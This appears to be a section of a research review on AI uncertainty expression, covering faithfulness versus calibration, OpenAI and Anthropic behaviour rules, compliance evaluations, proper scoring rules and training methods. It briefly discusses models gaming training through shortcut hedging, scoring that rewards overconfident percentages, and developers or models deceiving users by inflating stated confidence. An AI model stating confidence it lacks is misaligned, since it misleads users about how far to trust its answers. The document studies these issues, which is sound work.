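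*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that faithfulness is a more attainable goal than eliminating errors. A model can't always determine what is true, but it already contains the information about its own uncertainty. Faithfulness also applies to each answer, unlike calibration, which applies only to a group of answers. A faithful model would still make errors when it is confident and wrong. The paper calls these "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

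The weakness of this argument is that internal confidence, measured this way, shows only whether the model would give the same answer again. A model that has absorbed a popular myth may repeat it 20 times out of 20, and faithful wording would then express full confidence in the myth. Internal confidence can also be measured in other ways. The trivia test in an earlier section used the probability the model assigned to its answer being true, and no wording can match both measures if they differ. Faithfulness is still valuable because it rules out sounding sure about an answer the model would contradict on the next attempt. But users take "80%" to describe the answer, not the model's internal state, so when faithfulness and calibration conflict and developers have good evidence about accuracy, the calibrated number is more honest.

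### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

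The previous version, from OpenAI (2025), told models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also counted unnecessary hedging as a minor fault. By default, models were to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance, which may include some of this advice.

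Users may lose some information when an AI avoids percentages. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in percentages on three sets of factual questions. They converted the words to numbers using a small model trained on people's ratings of hedging phrases. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, in that order.

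| How the model expressed confidence | ECE (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Words, no instruction to hedge | 48 / 25 / 29 | 0.76 / 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Words, told to hedge when unsure | 34 / 21 / 23 | 0.81 / 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Percentages | 29 / 32 / 33 | 0.81 / 0.74 / 0.79 |

On the last two sets, confidence stated as a percentage was worse calibrated than confidence stated in words, but much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer can correct poor calibration afterwards but can't restore a distinction that the words never expressed.

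The instruction to hedge also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B on all three sets. Tao and colleagues contrast such gains with the poor results that Yona and colleagues got from prompting. But Tao and colleagues tested newer models, and the two studies measure different things. A model's hedges can become a better guide to its accuracy without closely matching how consistently it answers.

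Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should be both calibrated and faithful. Its uncertainty should fit the evidence, and it should not convey more or less confidence than it has. In Mowshowitz's view, the two companies' documents also differ more broadly, with OpenAI's consisting of rules of action and Anthropic's emphasising character and virtue.

### Whether the models comply

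OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 short conversations covering every text-related part of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Honesty and transparency were among the areas that improved.

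We can learn little about stated confidence from these figures. The conversations cover 225 rules, with fewer than three conversations per rule on average, and Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking, which received the highest score, also did the grading.

A grader who reads one answer can see whether it contains a hedge, but not whether the hedge matches the model's internal confidence. Estimating that confidence requires questioning the model repeatedly, and measuring calibration requires many answers that can be checked against the truth. A model could therefore pass every test of the uncertainty rules and still be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

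*SpecEval* (2025) is an outside check with a similar weakness. It audited 16 models from six developers, again using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the version of Anthropic's constitution then in use, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Because both figures combine many kinds of rules, direct measurements, such as those by Yona and Tao and their colleagues, are better evidence on uncertainty. They suggest that following a rule to express doubt is much easier than expressing the right amount of it.

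### How scoring can reward accurate confidence

Grading answers only as right or wrong doesn't reward accurate confidence. Developers can fix this by scoring the stated confidence too. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the real probability, and strictly proper if any other stated probability gets a worse average score.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a group of questions it can't tell apart, and states a confidence of $q$. Its score is $(1-q)^2$ when it is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong, and lower is better. On average it gets

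$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ is 70%. The remaining 0.21 comes from the model's inability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and no choice of $q$ can reduce it.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

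The last column gives the average absolute gap, without squaring, which is $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q$. This keeps falling as $q$ rises, so a model trained to minimise it would learn to state 100%. The radiology experiment used this kind of gap to measure accuracy, so its measure penalised justified uncertainty.

The Brier score isn't enough on its own if the model also chooses the answer. A model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A simple remedy is to add a point for being right. If the outcome $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

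$$y - (q-y)^2$$

A model that gives an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, and states $p$ as its confidence, scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. It scores 0.49 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, 0.09 for one that is 30% likely, and 0 for a deliberate error. The model therefore scores highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's real chance of being right.

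OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes doesn't guarantee that a model has an incentive to hedge, because that depends on the sizes of the penalties, which a ranking doesn't specify. If training gives 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −4 for a confident wrong one, the model does best by declining below a 50% chance of being right, hedging between 50% and 75%, and answering confidently above that. If only the last penalty changes, from −4 to −1.5, the ranking stays the same but hedging is never the best choice. The model then does best by declining below about 43% and answering confidently above that.

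### Training models to express it

One way to teach a model accurate wording is to correct its confidence first and then train it on the corrected phrases. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, did this with Google's Gemini 1.0 models:

1. The model answered a question, then judged whether its own answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" served as its raw confidence.
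2. On a separate set of questions, the researchers fitted a curve from raw confidence to the share of answers that were right. The curve could never fall, so it corrected the level of confidence without reversing the order (a method called isotonic regression).
3. They translated the corrected numbers into phrases, using a survey of how people interpret words such as "likely".
4. They trained the model on its own answers with these phrases attached.

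The trained models' phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same two trivia sets, especially when the phrase came after the answer. But the method failed on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models' raw confidence was poorly calibrated there, and correcting it didn't help enough for the researchers to use the result in training.

A shortage of data may have been part of the problem. The researchers had 2,000 questions for fitting the correction on the larger trivia set but only 100 on TruthfulQA. Divided evenly among five bands of confidence, 2,000 questions give 400 per band, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 4 points. With 100 questions, each band has 20, and the margin of error grows to about 18 points.

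More recently, Tao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen on hedged answers and report better calibration and discrimination on several question sets. There is also some evidence that such training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. In January 2026, researchers reported training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rewards for accurate confidence. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. This is encouraging, but a model that is usually wrong can achieve a low calibration error by always stating low confidence, so researchers would also need to measure discrimination.

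*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes other obstacles. A fixed set of training examples goes out of date as the model learns. If an example trains the model to write "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have. Rewards based on the model's latest answers avoid this problem because the scores change with the model. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of drawing on its internal confidence. The training could then appear to have worked until the model was given different kinds of questions.

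There may be some errors that no such training can teach a model to report. The same paper cites work in which models learned to "confess" deliberate violations of safety rules, but not their hallucinations. A model can't report an error if nothing inside it distinguishes that error from a right answer.

### What to do with a signal known to be biased

Until training solves the problem, a developer who knows that an AI's confidence is biased has to decide what to show users. For example, the weaker AI from the first section is 80% accurate on 50 easy questions and 30% accurate on 50 hard ones, but it shows 95% and 70% confidence. The table shows how many of the 100 questions two users get right. One is right 65% of the time on her own, and the other 20%. Both follow the AI when they think it is more likely to be right than they are.

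| Policy | User right 65% alone | User right 20% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Show the biased numbers | 55 | 55 |
| Add a warning that she applies exactly | 72.5 | 55 |
| Add a warning that makes her ignore the AI | 65 | 20 |
| Correct the numbers to 80% and 30% | 72.5 | 55 |
| Lean low, showing 60% and 10% | 65 | 50 |
| Withhold the numbers | 65 | 55 |
| Decline the hard questions | 72.5 | 50 |

Showing the raw numbers preserves all the information they contain, and people who use the AI often and get quick feedback may learn to interpret them. But the developer knows the numbers are wrong, and most users don't. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model that deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding is lying by omission. The rule doesn't apply to companies, but it is hard to see why a company should hold itself to a lower standard.

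A warning removes that objection. Users should be told about a bias that the developer can't remove, even if the warning barely improves their results, as in the city experiment, because otherwise they can't judge how much to check. The argument against warnings is that they leave users to make a correction that the developer could make better, and the table shows how much a user with little knowledge loses if she responds by ignoring the AI. A track record is more useful than the word "overconfident". If users learn that 80% of the answers marked "95%" were right on similar questions, they can at least read "95%" as 80%, though that figure is an average and may not fit an unusual question.

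Correcting the numbers before display does at least as well as any other policy for both users, and neither of them has to do anything. The main objection is that a correction fitted to past questions may be wrong for a different mix of questions, because of the hard-easy effect, and may look more trustworthy than the raw number did. Each new version of the model also needs a new correction. These are reasons to keep checking the correction and to tell users where it hasn't been tested, but not to show numbers the developer already knows are wrong.

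The best case for leaning low comes from this uncertainty. If a developer's estimate of the AI's accuracy is 80%, give or take 4 points, stating 76% costs little and guards against the worst outcome in OpenAI's ranking, a confident wrong answer. A larger reduction makes good advice look worthless, as happens to both users in the table. It can also enter through training. If developers double the Brier penalty for wrong answers only, a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating

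$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 2 \times 0.3} \approx 54\%$$

A user who has already allowed for her own stakes would then be cautious twice.

Withholding the numbers is reasonable if they are so poor that people would do better without them. It protects the first user from the overconfident numbers, though not as well as correcting them would. A chatbot, however, may have no neutral way to withhold confidence. In the test with capital cities, people relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatically confident ones, so removing a hedge effectively raises the stated confidence.

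The AI could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which leaves the user no number to misread. For the first user, this works as well as correction. It harms the second, whose own answer is less reliable than one that is 30% likely to be right. Declining also discards many right answers, as the simulation in an earlier section showed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* recommends hedging instead, which keeps those answers available as hypotheses. Declining makes more sense when the user has a better source. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should decline to guess the output of a cryptographic function and instead name a tool that can compute it.

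Developers may object to any policy that makes doubt visible, because users prefer decisive answers and may mistake hedging for incompetence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* argues in response that an AI can flag doubt about a specific detail, such as one date or one line of code, and keep the rest of the answer decisive. This makes hedging less annoying, but developers still face commercial pressure to make their AI sound sure.

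### Whether well-meant exaggeration is manipulation

A developer could also exaggerate the AI's confidence, which made people more accurate in the painting experiment. The argument for doing this is that users' beliefs being accurate matters more than the AI's stated number being accurate. Good teachers and doctors also adapt what they say to how people will take it.

The first difficulty is that listeners interpret stated confidence differently. Suppose the correct figure is 80%, and half of listeners hear "80%" as 65% and "92%" as 80%, while the other half take both numbers at face value. If the AI states 80%, the first half's estimate is 15 points too low and the second half's is correct. If it states 92%, the first half's estimate is correct and the second half's is 12 points too high. The average error falls from 7.5 points to 6, but only because the developer has misled the people who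 trusted the AI most. Anyone in that group who acts only on answers above 85% will now follow answers they would have wanted to check.

Developers' written rules mostly count against exaggeration. OpenAI's 2025 text bars even white lies. Its rule against steering users is less clearly relevant, because it concerns a model pursuing its own agenda, whereas the exaggeration here is meant to make users more accurate. The company deploying the model can override the ban on lying with an explicit instruction, although using the model to mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies. The 2026 version, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the user's judgment with the model's own. Anthropic's constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign of trouble.

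The most useful test here is whether the adjustment still works once the user knows about it. Confidence adjusted to the user's own, as in the card game, passes this test, while exaggeration fails it, as explained earlier. The user could consent to exaggeration in advance, as people do when they set a clock five minutes fast, but she would probably start to discount the numbers.

Choosing words to suit the listener is also different from exaggerating a percentage. "Probably" has no exact meaning apart from how people understand it, so a developer who picks the phrase that most people hear as 80% is translating the number, as Chaudhry and colleagues did with their survey. But "92%" already has a meaning, and an AI that is right 80% of the time makes a false claim when it states that figure. This is deception, whether or not it counts as manipulation. The developer also has an obvious motive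 to overestimate how much exaggeration users need, since people who trust a product more will use it more.
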